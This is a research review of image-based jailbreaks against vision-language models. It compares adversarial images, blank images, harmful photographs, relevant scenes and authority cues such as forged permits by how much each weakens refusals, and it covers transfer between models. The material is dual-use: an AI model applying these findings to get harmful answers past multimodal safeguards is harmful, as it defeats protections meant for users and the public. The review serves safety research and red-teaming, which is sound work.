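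Adding a blank image raised the success rate substantially over text alone. Unrelated pictures raised it a little more, and matching pictures raised it the most. The matching pictures showed nothing harmful. For fraud, they showed scenes such as a business meeting. Since all the starting pictures looked benign, the experiment shows that relevance helps among harmless pictures, but not how a harmful one would have done.

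In an appendix, Hao and colleagues argue from one example that a picture that is too explicitly harmful triggers the model's refusal. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite Li and colleagues for the opposite tendency, that more harmful pictures go with more harmful answers. Both could be true of different pictures or requests, but one refused example is hardly enough to show that harmless pictures work better.

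The same paper has the most direct evidence that the lowest loss isn't the best guide to an image's success rate. Hao and colleagues saved images at different points in the optimisation, tested each one, and found that the most successful usually had a loss somewhat above the minimum. They attribute this to sharp minima, where an image works only under almost exactly the conditions of training and a slightly different request can make it fail. In a flat region of the loss, a change of request has less effect. This fits with the uneven results of loosening the budget, because an optimisation with more freedom may find a sharper minimum.

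Their headline success rates of 77.75% on MiniGPT-4 and 82.80% on LLaVA are hard to use as evidence about appearance, partly because the method submits several images for each request, while the earlier methods in the comparison used one. The averages also include financial advice and health consultation, where text alone already succeeded at least 76% of the time. Across all 13 subjects, text alone averaged 32.71% on MiniGPT-4 and 39.83% on LLaVA. When a simple filter removed near-duplicate images, the success rate on MiniGPT-4 fell by 22.99%.

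*Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (2024) started from openly harmful pictures and compared three ways of choosing one: at random from a collection of harmful images, from the same broad class as the request, or by the closest match in CLIP's embedding space. A closer match raised the success rate, so relevance helped here too. The comparison didn't include an equally relevant harmless starting picture, just as Hao and colleagues' experiment lacked an equally relevant harmful one.

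Starting from a harmful picture also makes it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, collected harmful images to match eight classes of request and reported high success, including on models they hadn't optimised the images against. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, suspect that the pictures inflated the score. They report that the earlier paper counted answers that partly followed the request and partly described the picture as one kind of success. Niu and colleagues state that irrelevant answers count as failures, but a description of a grenade isn't clearly irrelevant to a question about explosives.

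Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images from two starting points, random noise and an ordinary photograph, and report that the choice "made no difference". This is the cleanest published comparison of noise with a natural picture, since the same team attacked the same models with the same procedure. However, they used only one photograph and give no separate figures for the two starting points. They also mention no perturbation budget, and without one, a photograph may no longer look like a photograph after a long optimisation. They therefore found no advantage in starting from a natural image, but didn't establish whether the finished image looked natural.

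### Does an image that works on one model work on another?

Whether a disguise is useful also depends on where the image will end up. An attacker who plants a picture for strangers to find usually doesn't know which model will process it, so the image has to transfer between models. Qi and colleagues measured transfer between their three models at every budget. The image with the tightest budget transferred best in four of the six pairings of source and target, and the unrestricted image did so in only one. When they optimised images on MiniGPT-4 and tried them on LLaVA, for instance, toxicity was 17.9% with the tightest budget and 6.5% with no restriction, compared with 9.2% for a clean image. Their summary table hides this pattern because it shows only the strongest of the four images for each pairing.

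Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer on a far larger scale, with more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built for the study. They varied the encoder, the language model, its safety training and the data used to optimise the image. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful each answer was. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, and optimisation took about as long whether or not the language model had received safety training. An image almost never jailbroke a model other than its target, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model.

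An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and took about as many steps as an attack on a single model, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

Images transferred only between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data, and optimised an image against one of them. The rating rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, and reached about 87.5% on the attacked model. When they kept training a single model on the same data, an image made for the early version had little effect on the final one, with a rating of about 40% against a baseline of about 30%. An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target transferred almost fully to most targets, but never to a model whose connection between encoder and language model was first trained in a separate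 stage. This failure suggests that the way image vectors enter the language model strongly affects transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer a possible reason for the failures, which bears on how much an attack loses by having to look harmless. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has almost two million digits, while the number of possible short strings in comparable text attacks has about a hundred. With so much freedom, the optimisation may nearly always find a pattern that exploits a quirk of the one model, or the eight models, it is run against. They conclude that reliable transfer might require tighter constraints on the image.

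Later work has mostly supported these findings, but has also found ways around them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimised text jailbreaks on two VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others from the model family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. These could transfer where image jailbreaks had not. The proposed reason is that all the models receive text in a shared form, while an image acts through internal representations that differ between models. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that adversarial images can transfer from a public base model to privately fine-tuned versions of it, which are the kind of near-copies Schaeffer and colleagues had in mind.

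In 2026, Cui and colleagues obtained wider transfer by restricting the image during optimisation and by rewarding answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models and three commercial ones:

| Test | No attack | Method of Qi and colleagues | Method of Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.57% | 41.46% | 71.05% |
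| AdvBench, five open models | 5.96% | 5.61% | 52.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.10% | 28.16% | 58.50% |
| Mixed requests, three commercial models | 20.00% | 11.48% | 32.26% |

The commercial models were small (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku), and the mixed set left out the most harmful requests. The gains on these models were modest. On Claude-3-haiku, for example, the rate rose from 6% to 16%.

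Part of the gain comes from the wording of the request, which the method also changes. Cui and colleagues tested the changed wording without the image. On SafeBench, the average success rate over four of the open models was 40.79% with the wording alone and 71.83% with the image added. On LLaVA-1.6, however, the wording alone succeeded 92.06% of the time, and adding the image lowered the rate to 88.25%.

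They also tested the image without its restrictions, which is the closest thing to a direct test of how much a restriction weakens an image. On SafeBench, the unrestricted image did better than the restricted one on the model it was made for (89.84% against 81.59%) but much worse on other models (51.99% against 71.83%). On AdvBench, the restricted image did better on both the original model and the others. So at least some restrictions can slightly weaken an image on the model it was made for and strengthen it on others.

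The restrictions were there to favour coarse, smooth patterns that survive being moved or resized, not to make the image look harmless. The resulting images show visible shapes that resemble writing, while images made without the restrictions have no recognisable structure. A viewer would see nothing harmful in either, but the restrictions that helped the image transfer probably also made it more conspicuous. Hao and colleagues report success rates of 39.84% to 60.11% on three commercial models with images that stay close to a natural-looking picture. This might suggest that an image can transfer and still look harmless, but they give no rates for those models without the images, so it isn't clear how much the images contributed.

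### Encoders that resist small changes

Everything about disguised content depends on an ordinary encoder giving nearly the same embedding to pictures that look different. Adversarial training could change that. It trains a network on images altered to mislead it, until small alterations have little effect. For an encoder, the aim would be

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ δ

for every image x′ within the perturbation budget of x, where δ is some small distance. If an encoder meets this condition, then for any harmful target t,

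‖E(x′) − E(t)‖ ≥ ‖E(x) − E(t)‖ − δ

Suppose the embeddings of a garden photograph and a weapon photograph lie 10 units apart, and the permitted alterations can move the garden photograph's embedding by at most δ = 2 units. The two embeddings will then stay at least 8 units apart, so matching them fails.

An attacker could respond by making larger changes. In research on image classifiers, large perturbations that mislead a hardened network tend to resemble the target class. A picture altered until such a network labels it a dog often starts to show fur and ears, whereas the changes that mislead an ordinary network may look like noise. If vision encoders behave the same way, hidden content would have to become visible to work, and a garden image optimised to encode a weapon would begin to look like a weapon.

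This is an inference from classifiers to VLM jailbreaks, since none of the jailbreak experiments described above used a hardened encoder. It may not fully hold. Adversarial training makes the condition on δ roughly true for the alterations it tries, but doesn't guarantee it for all alterations. An attacker who starts from noise isn't altering a photograph at all. Images like those of Qi and colleagues also don't have to imitate a harmful picture. Any embedding that stops the language model from refusing will do, and there is no particular reason for such an embedding to correspond to something a person would recognise.

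Qi and colleagues are sceptical of adversarial training. They think it takes too much compute for models as large as language models, and most such defences assume the model outputs a label from a fixed list rather than free text. Hardening only the encoder would partly avoid both problems, since the encoder is usually much smaller and the condition above needs no labels. It would not address their other objection, that a user attacking a model has no need to keep the changes to an image small.

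Even a perfectly hardened encoder would pass an openly harmful photograph to the language model much as an ordinary one does. Poppi and colleagues, by contrast, retrained encoders to give unsafe pictures safer embeddings. Hardening could stop attackers from hiding harmful content in a harmless-looking picture, but that would help only if a person or a filter was checking the pictures.

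## Visibly harmful pictures compared with blank ones

None of the experiments with optimised images compared a visibly harmful picture with a harmless one. Li and colleagues came closer, using ordinary photographs, in their 2024 paper, which is usually called HADES after its jailbreak method.

Their test set has 750 harmful requests in five categories: violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. GPT-4 wrote 50 keywords for each category and three requests around each keyword. For each keyword, the team took five pictures from a Google search and used CLIP to choose the best match, so the 750 requests appear to share about 250 photographs. Each model received every request as text only, with a blank image, and with the photograph. The wording stayed the same, and nobody altered the photographs to disguise them or to strengthen their effect. These are the average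 attack success rates:

| Model | Text only | Blank image | Harmful photograph | Rise from blank image | Further rise from photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.13% | 54.13% | 68.13% | +28.00 | +14.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | 26.67% | 51.73% | 62.80% | +25.06 | +11.07 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.67% | 34.00% | 43.87% | +25.33 | +9.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.80% | 8.80% | 23.47% | +6.00 | +14.67 |
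| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00% | 23.33% | 30.67% | +23.33 | +7.34 |
| GPT-4V | 4.80% | 3.87% | 7.20% | −0.93 | +3.33 |

(LoRA is a training method that adjusts far fewer parameters than full training.)

Every model gave harmful answers more often, on average, with the harmful photographs than with the blank images. The same was true in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and category. The three exceptions were all for GPT-4V, which gave the same number of harmful answers with both kinds of image on animal abuse and self-harm, and one fewer with the photographs on violence. Its small average rise came from financial crime (4.67% to 14.00%) and privacy (6.00% to 14.00%).

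An image doesn't have to look benign to weaken these models' refusals. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 68.13% of requests with a visibly harmful photograph attached, compared with 26.13% without one. It's less clear how much of that increase came from the harmful content of the photographs.

### How much any image adds

LLaVA-1.5 gave 196 harmful answers with text only, 406 with a blank image and 511 with a harmful photograph. The total rise is 315 answers, or 42.00 percentage points. Attaching a blank image accounts for two-thirds of that rise (210 answers, 28.00 points), and the content of the photograph accounts for the rest (105 answers, 14.00 points).

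The blank image's share was about as large for MiniGPT-v2, Gemini Pro Vision and the LoRA version, at 69% to 76%, but only 29% for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 build on the same language model, but MiniGPT-4's developers left it frozen when they added vision. Li and colleagues infer that training a language model on images damages its safety alignment, and that more extensive training does more damage. The results for these two models are consistent with this, although the models also differ in other ways. The paper's summary that images raise the rate whatever they show does not hold for GPT-4V, whose rate fell slightly with a blank image.

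Gemini Pro Vision's text-only rate is zero in all five categories, which may be due more to a filter, or to how the service handled requests without an image, than to the model's own refusals. If so, the table overstates the blank image's effect. The paper also measures increases relative to the underlying language model, so it reports LLaVA-1.5's rise as 39.20 points instead of 42.00.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found an even larger effect in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They took 1,110 malicious requests that came with harmless photographs and tested each with its photograph, with random noise added to the photograph, with a blank image, and with no image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the requests with no image, 56.87% with a blank image, 57.21% with the noisy photograph and 61.53% with the original photograph.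 The 13B version gave more unsafe answers with blank images than with photographs (38.51% against 31.80%). The judge counted only refusals as safe, so these rates are probably too high, but that shouldn't affect the comparison between images much.

The picture seems to matter less when the text is already a jailbreak. *JailBreakV* (2024) reports that ready-made jailbreak templates on LLaVA-1.5-7B had success rates of 62.0% with blank images, 62.9% with nature pictures and 65.2% with generated ones.

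Blank images may make models refuse less often because they push a model's internal activations towards the side it associates with safe requests, as *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found. But they make some models refuse more often. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, adding a blank image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% in one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but raised them from 87.2% to 95.4% in another version that had received safety training on images. Liu, Shang and colleagues similarly found that the same kind of safety training cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate with a blank image from 56.87% to 0.00%. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) also reports a pilot study in which a blank image made a model refuse harmful requests more often, and then describes optimising an image for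 use as a defence.

The blank-image experiment also tested whether the extra length of the input caused the shift. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, neutral text of the same length didn't reproduce it. An everyday photograph usually shifted a model about as far as a blank image did, and in the same direction. An attack that adds an image should therefore be compared with a blank image. Compared with text alone, HADES's harmful photographs would appear to have three times their actual effect on LLaVA-1.5.

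### Making the pictures more harmful

The second half of the HADES paper builds an attack from these findings. It moves the harmful keyword from the text into a picture of the word, adds a generated picture of a harmful scene, and, for open models, adds an optimised image. The ablation, which adds the components one at a time, gave these success rates:

| Model | Keyword shown as a picture | Generated harmful picture added | Optimised image added |
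|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.13% | 78.53% | 90.26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | 48.00% | 78.93% | 88.93% |
| LLaVA (Llama 2) | 37.60% | 64.93% | 82.53% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 51.33% | 71.60% | Not tested |
| GPT-4V | 3.20% | 15.07% | Not tested |

The generated picture raised the success rate by 12 to 31 points, and the rate rose further as the team made the picture more harmful over several rounds. More harmful pictures seem to produce more harmful answers, and this trend is better evidence than a single comparison with a blank image.

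The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of harmfulness. Li and colleagues judged how harmful each picture was from a written caption, and a round that made the caption more harmful could also have made the picture a clearer illustration of the request. They attribute part of the gain to relevance, because the generated pictures always showed scenes related to the request, which helped models that had trouble reading the displayed keyword.

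Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, object that HADES also changes the text, so the whole gain can't be credited to the image. The objection doesn't apply to the earlier comparison with blank images, or to the step that added the generated picture, since the wording was the same before and after that step. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, partly because the open models had up to five tries at recognising the displayed keyword.

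### Did the harm cause the increase?

Li and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness of a model's answers is "positively correlated" with the harmfulness of the image. As a description of their results, that is fair. To get from there to a cause takes a longer argument:

1. With the wording fixed, harmful photographs drew more harmful answers than blank images did.
2. Those extra answers gave harmful help, and weren't errors by the judge.
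3. The photographs differed from the blank images only in being harmful.
4. Therefore the harm in the photographs caused the increase.

The data support the comparison with blank images well for five of the six models. The support is weaker for GPT-4V, where the difference is 25 extra answers out of 750.

Judge error is a moderate concern, because a classifier trained on text may mistake a description of a violent photograph for harmful help. Such mistakes probably can't explain all of a gap as large as MiniGPT-4's, from 66 harmful answers to 176, but they could explain part of it.

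The argument fails at the claim that only harm differed. A photograph of an injured dog shows a real scene, it shows the subject of a request about hurting dogs, and it shows harm, while a blank image does none of these things. If the effects simply add up, then

(rate with harmful photograph) − (rate with blank image) = c + r + h

where c is the effect of showing any real scene, r the effect of relevance and h the effect of harm. For LLaVA-1.5 the left side is 14.00 points, and the experiment can't divide that among the three. It would have come out the same with r = 14 and h = 0.

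In Liu, Shang and colleagues' experiment, replacing a blank image with a harmless photograph changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate by +4.66 points on one set of requests and −2.42 on another, so c is probably small for that model and may have either sign. That leaves r and h, and the way Li and colleagues chose their photographs favours r. They used CLIP to select each one for how well it matched a keyword, not for how harmful it looked. A keyword about privacy or fraud could easily have produced a relevant photograph that looked harmless, such as one of somebody at a desk.

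The HADES comparison can't separate the effects of harm and relevance, because the pictures it compares with blank ones were all chosen to be both harmful and relevant. It lacks two controls. One is a harmless picture on the same subject, such as a healthy dog attached to the request about hurting dogs. If it raised the success rate as much as the injured dog did, relevance would be enough to explain the result. The other is a harmful picture on a different subject, such as a burglary attached to the same request. If that also raised the rate well above the blank image's, and a harmless picture on a different subject did not, harm would have an effect of its own. Later experiments have tried to separate the two effects.

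### Models from 2025 and 2026

The closest replication, by a different team, is *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten newer open models on 472 harmful requests, each with no image, with a blank image, with a random harmless photograph, and with a harmful scene matched to the request. GPT-4o labelled every answer as a refusal or as harmful compliance. The table gives refusal rates, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

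| Model | Text only | Blank image | Harmless photograph | Harmful picture | Harmful minus blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% | −8.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% | −4.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 87.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.5% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% | −0.4 |
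| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.1% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 91.5% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | +1.3 |

On three of the ten models, the harmful picture weakened refusals noticeably more than the blank image did. On the other seven, the change in refusal rate from the blank image to the harmful picture ranged from −0.8 to +1.3 points, where one request equals 0.2 points. Across all ten models, the refusal rate averaged 1.6 points lower with the harmful picture than with the blank image. In HADES, by contrast, harmful photographs raised attack success rates by 3 to 15 points.

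Gemma-4-31B is the best candidate for a model on which the harmful picture lowered the attack success rate. It refused about six more requests with the harmful picture than with a blank image. But it refused exactly as often with a random harmless photograph as with the harmful picture, so there's no sign that the harmful content caused the extra refusals.

A random harmless photograph produced more refusals than a blank image on all ten models. If Li, Zhang and colleagues had used that photograph as the baseline, the harmful picture would have lowered refusals by an average of 4.1 points, with a drop on nine models (14.0 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and no change on Gemma-4-31B. Using a blank image as the baseline therefore understates how effective harmful pictures are relative to everyday ones on these models. However, the harmless photographs were unrelated to the requests, so this comparison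 can't separate the effect of a picture's harmfulness from the effect of its relevance.

The choice of requests probably made the effects smaller, because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This left out many borderline requests, where a picture might change the decision. They conclude that a request's wording affects refusal more than the picture does, and acknowledge that this applies to requests that models firmly refuse. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* calls the conclusion incorrect, but the two papers' data disagree much less than that suggests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 97.0% to 98.5% in one paper and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the other. Both also found that Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter and InternVL3.5-8B slightly looser. The text clearly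 matters most for flagrant requests, but in Li, Zhang and colleagues' own table, blank images changed two models' refusal rates by 7 to 10 points.

Other recent results suggest that pictures can still weaken models' safeguards considerably. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell by 31.61% on average across four open models when the requests went from text only to text with images. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell from about 80% to below 50%. That comparison has no blank image, and the version with images may state the harmful intent less explicitly, although the models mostly recognised it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, attacks using pictures of dangerous scenes succeeded 43.22% of the time, compared with 36.96% for blank images.

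Some newer models show an effect in the same direction as the HADES result, but often not of the same size, and a blank image no longer reliably weakens refusals. Better safety training is a likely reason, though the replication also used different requests, pictures and judge. The replication covered only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The closest evidence in these experiments for the largest commercial models comes from GPT-4V, where a harmful photograph added 3.33 points in 2024.

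## Harm in the picture or relevance to the request

The photographs in the HADES comparison were both harmful and relevant to the requests, so either property could explain why they weakened refusals more than blank images did. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports separate correlations for HADES pictures: success rates rose with the amount of harmful content and with how closely the picture matched the text, so either or both could matter.

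If the picture helps the attack because it is harmful, disguising it weakens the attack, and filtering out violent or illegal images removes the effect. If it helps because it is relevant to the request, an ordinary photograph of the right subject works as well as a shocking one. That photograph would look benign without any optimisation, and the filter would let it through.

### An experiment with four kinds of picture

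An experiment could separate the two properties by varying them independently. Suppose the request is for help breaking into cars:

| | On the subject of the request | On another subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful-looking** | A: a thief smashing a car window | B: a street fight |
| **Harmless-looking** | C: a parked car | D: a bowl of fruit |

Each request would go to the model with each kind of picture, always in the same words. If the letters also stand for the success rates, then

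effect of harm = A − C on the subject, and B − D off it

effect of relevance = A − B for harmful pictures, and C − D for harmless ones

The experiment needs all four cells because the effect of harm may depend on whether the picture is relevant. If A is 40%, B is 20%, C is 38% and D is 30%, relevance adds 20 points among harmful pictures (A minus B) but only 8 among harmless ones (C minus D). The difference is larger among harmful pictures because the street fight makes the model refuse more often than the bowl of fruit does. Harm adds 2 points when the picture is relevant and subtracts 10 when it is not, so a single figure for "the effect of harm" would mislead.

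The pictures should come from one source, and people should check which of them look harmful. The experiment would also need many requests. Chen and colleagues, who ran the closest thing to a comparison of A with B, estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference requires 830 requests, each tested both ways. Testing whether the effect of harm depends on relevance would take roughly twice as many requests, because it involves four noisy rates instead of two.

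Two experiments from 2026 each cover three of the four combinations of harm and relevance. MMJailBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, leaves out harmful pictures that are unrelated to the request (B). The experiment by Chen and colleagues leaves out harmless pictures that are related to the request (C).

### Dangerous scenes and official documents

To build MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues combined each of 272 harmful goals with six styles of wording, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the request, as typed text or as writing in an image. They ran the resulting 16,320 test cases on 16 models and collected 261,120 answers.

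All five kinds of picture relate to the goal, but only one shows a dangerous scene. The others show a work setting, a person in a professional role, an identity credential, or a document authorising the activity. A further test used neutral pictures or none. The middle column of the table below gives the success rates Wang and colleagues report for these conditions. The right-hand column averages their separate figures for the 16 models.

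| Picture | Reported comparison | Average of all 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | 46.7% |
| Identity credential | 45.24% | 46.0% |
| Work setting | 44.87% | 46.1% |
| Professional role | 43.60% | 44.0% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.22% | 45.3% |
| Blank image | 36.96% | Not reported |
| Random noise | 35.53% | Not reported |
| Nature picture | 35.49% | Not reported |
| No image | 34.77% | Not reported |

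Wang and colleagues report that dangerous scenes beat blank images by 6.26 points but came last among the five relevant kinds of image, and that a respectable-looking picture did better. If they had tested only dangerous scenes and blank images, the result would have looked like more evidence that harmful pictures weaken refusals.

The work settings are probably the closest thing here to harmless pictures of a relevant subject. They did 9.38 points better than nature pictures (C − D), and dangerous scenes did 1.65 points worse than work settings (A − C). On these figures, relevance can account for the dangerous scenes' whole advantage over nature pictures, and the danger adds nothing. However, the pictures are machine-generated, and Wang and colleagues filtered them for relevance, quality and readability, not for how harmful they looked, so some of the "dangerous" scenes may be fairly tame.

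The ranking of the five relevant kinds of picture is much less certain than their lead over the neutral pictures. Wang and colleagues don't name the models behind the comparison, but its five relevant rows match the averages of just four: Step3-VL-10B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, Gemma-3-12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They discuss the same four in their appendix when they compare relevant pictures with neutral ones, so the no-image and neutral rows almost certainly cover only those models too.

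Across all 16 models, dangerous scenes rank fourth instead of last, and the most and least successful kinds of picture differ by only 2.7 points. Authorisation documents beat dangerous scenes on all four selected models, but on only nine of the 16. About half of the documents' average lead over dangerous scenes comes from GLM-4.6V, where documents succeeded 82.08% of the time and dangerous scenes 70.74%. Dangerous scenes were the most successful kind on four models and the least successful on five.

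Neutral pictures may still affect individual models despite the low figures, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, a blank image raised Gemma-3-12B's refusals of harmful requests from 76.9% to 92.5% and lowered those of GLM-4.6V-Flash, in its reasoning mode, from 77.1% to 60.7%. The average of the two only fell from 77.0% to 76.6%. The four models in MMJailBench may also differ in this way, since Wang and colleagues mention that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded relatively often with no image.

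The kind of picture made little difference to the models that refused most. The attack success rate against GPT-5 varied by 0.8 points across the five relevant kinds, from 1.69% with dangerous scenes to 2.48% with identity credentials, a difference of about 26 answers out of 3,264. The rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by 2.0 points, from 8.06% with dangerous scenes to 10.02% with authorisation documents. There is little room for one kind of picture to do worse than another when nearly every attack fails. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own, although in a validation test the success rates based on its judgments differed from those of human experts by only 0.3%.

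Wording affected attack success far more than the choice between a menacing picture and a bland one. Varying the kind of relevant picture changed the attack success rate by 0.8 to 11.3 points, depending on the model, while varying the style of wording changed it by 8.8 to 90.8 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ranges were 3.4 points for pictures and 90.8 for wording.

### Does an official-looking picture add authority?

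Wang and colleagues attribute the success of pictures of documents and credentials to authority, meaning that the picture makes a request look legitimate and the model relies too much on that. If they are right, authority is a third property, separate from harm and relevance. For example, pictures of a parked car and of a permit to test car locks are both harmless and relevant to a request about breaking into cars, but only the permit offers a reason to help.

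Their data support this only weakly. Pictures of people in professional roles also suggest expertise, yet they had the lowest average of the five kinds across the 16 models. Work settings, which mostly show no sign of permission, did about as well as identity credentials. Documents and credentials also differ from the other pictures in ways unrelated to authority, since they contain readable text and came from a different image generator. A document with the same layout that refused permission, or gave it for something unrelated, would be a useful control.

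Some evidence suggests the same weakness exists outside jailbreaking. *GradeTrap* (2026) reports that signs of authority in images shifted the judgements of commercial VLMs even when the models were explicitly instructed to ignore them. The questions were synthetic, no domain experts validated them, and a language model classified most of the answers. Still, the result makes the explanation more plausible, because shifting a judgement doesn't require overcoming refusal training.

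Authority cues complicate the question of whether an image has to look benign. A forged permit looks harmless and may work better than a picture of a crime. If it does, it works because it appears to show authorization, not because it hides harmful content from the model.

### Requests written in the picture

In MMJailBench, requests written in an image succeeded 40.59% of the time, compared with 50.70% for the same requests as typed text. Misunderstood requests explain only a small part of this gap. The models misunderstood 4.14% of the requests in images and 0.37% of the typed ones, and excluding those cases, the success rates were 42.34% and 50.89%.

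Three models also account for about three-quarters of this average gap: LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (50.5 points), Kimi K2.5 (34.6) and Gemini 3 Flash (34.3). The remaining figures are consistent only if some of the other models answered displayed requests more often than typed ones. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two forms differed by 0.8 points.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three reasoning models that had received simple written safety guidance along with each request. With 100 requests from FigStep, a benchmark of requests displayed as images, the success rates were:

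| Model | Harmful request as text | Harmful request in the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

The two results can both be right. The guidance may have been much better at stopping typed requests than displayed ones, which would create a gap that doesn't exist without it. The models and requests also differ. Displaying an instruction in an image can therefore make an attack stronger or weaker, depending on the model and its safeguards.

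Models also seem to refuse written harm more readily than depicted harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues paired pictures with a neutral question about the activity shown, so any harmful content had to come from the picture. All ten models they tested refused more often when the picture displayed a harmful request in words than when it showed a harmful scene. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the refusal rates were 61.7% and 10.4%. However, a scene is vaguer than a sentence, so a model can often answer harmlessly, and not every answer counted as compliance was a failure.

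### Giving each request another request's scene

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of relevance by keeping the same harmful scenes and changing only the request each was paired with. They used 313 harmful requests and five main models. The images were composites from an existing attack, each showing the written request with pictures around it. The accompanying typed text was harmless and the same in every condition.

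In the relevant condition, an image generator drew the surrounding scenes for each request. In the swapped condition, each request received scenes drawn for a different one. Both conditions use the same set of scenes, so their total harmfulness is the same. The layout is also the same, as are the average image file size and the average variety of pixel values. The swapped composites matched their requests less well on a standard measure of similarity between image and text (0.196 against 0.254).

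Two other conditions filled the same space with ordinary unrelated photographs or with random noise. These are the success rates with one answer per request:

| Model | Scenes for this request | Scenes for another request | Unrelated photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 26% | 32% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66% | 60% | 41% | 73% |
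| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84% | 81% | 86% | 85% |

The swap caused a statistically significant drop in the success rate only on Qwen3-VL-8B. When Chen and colleagues then collected three answers per request on that model, the rate fell from 23.2% to 11.3%. Five of their 13 main tests remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing, but the swap's effect is the only one they attribute to a single measured property of the image. They say they wrote their rule for such attributions after collecting the data, and they call for a fresh replication.

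The swap has no significant effect on the other four models, but relevance may still affect them. With 313 requests, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 10 points. Gemma-3-4B's drop of 6 points is at the low end of that range, and GLM-4.1V's rate was so high in every condition that the choice of scenes could hardly raise it.

Claude's figures are mostly uninterpretable because Anthropic's service returned an empty reply or an error for all 313 composites with noise, 130 composites with relevant scenes and only 3 with swapped scenes. Chen and colleagues couldn't establish why. Among the requests that got an answer, those with relevant scenes succeeded 37.7% of the time and those with swapped scenes 26.1%, a gap similar to Qwen's. But a large share of the requests with relevant scenes got no answer, so the ones that did may not be typical.

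On 119 requests from another benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate also fell after the swap, from 34% to 28%. This is weaker evidence, because the test could reliably detect only drops of about 13 points or more.

Every composite in the swap experiment displays the harmful request in writing, so a person who reads it would see harmful content whichever scenes surround it. The experiment therefore shows how extra scenes change the success of a picture that already looks harmful, but not whether an attacker can do just as well by attaching a harmless photograph to a typed request.

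### Relevance, or harm in the wrong place?

The obvious explanation is that a relevant scene helps the attack and the swap removes that help. Chen and colleagues do not rule out another explanation, that a harmful scene on a different subject makes the model less likely to comply. A request about fraud paired with a scene of a stabbing gives the model two reasons to refuse. If this second explanation is right, the relevant scenes might have no effect, and the replacement scenes would account for the whole difference in compliance.

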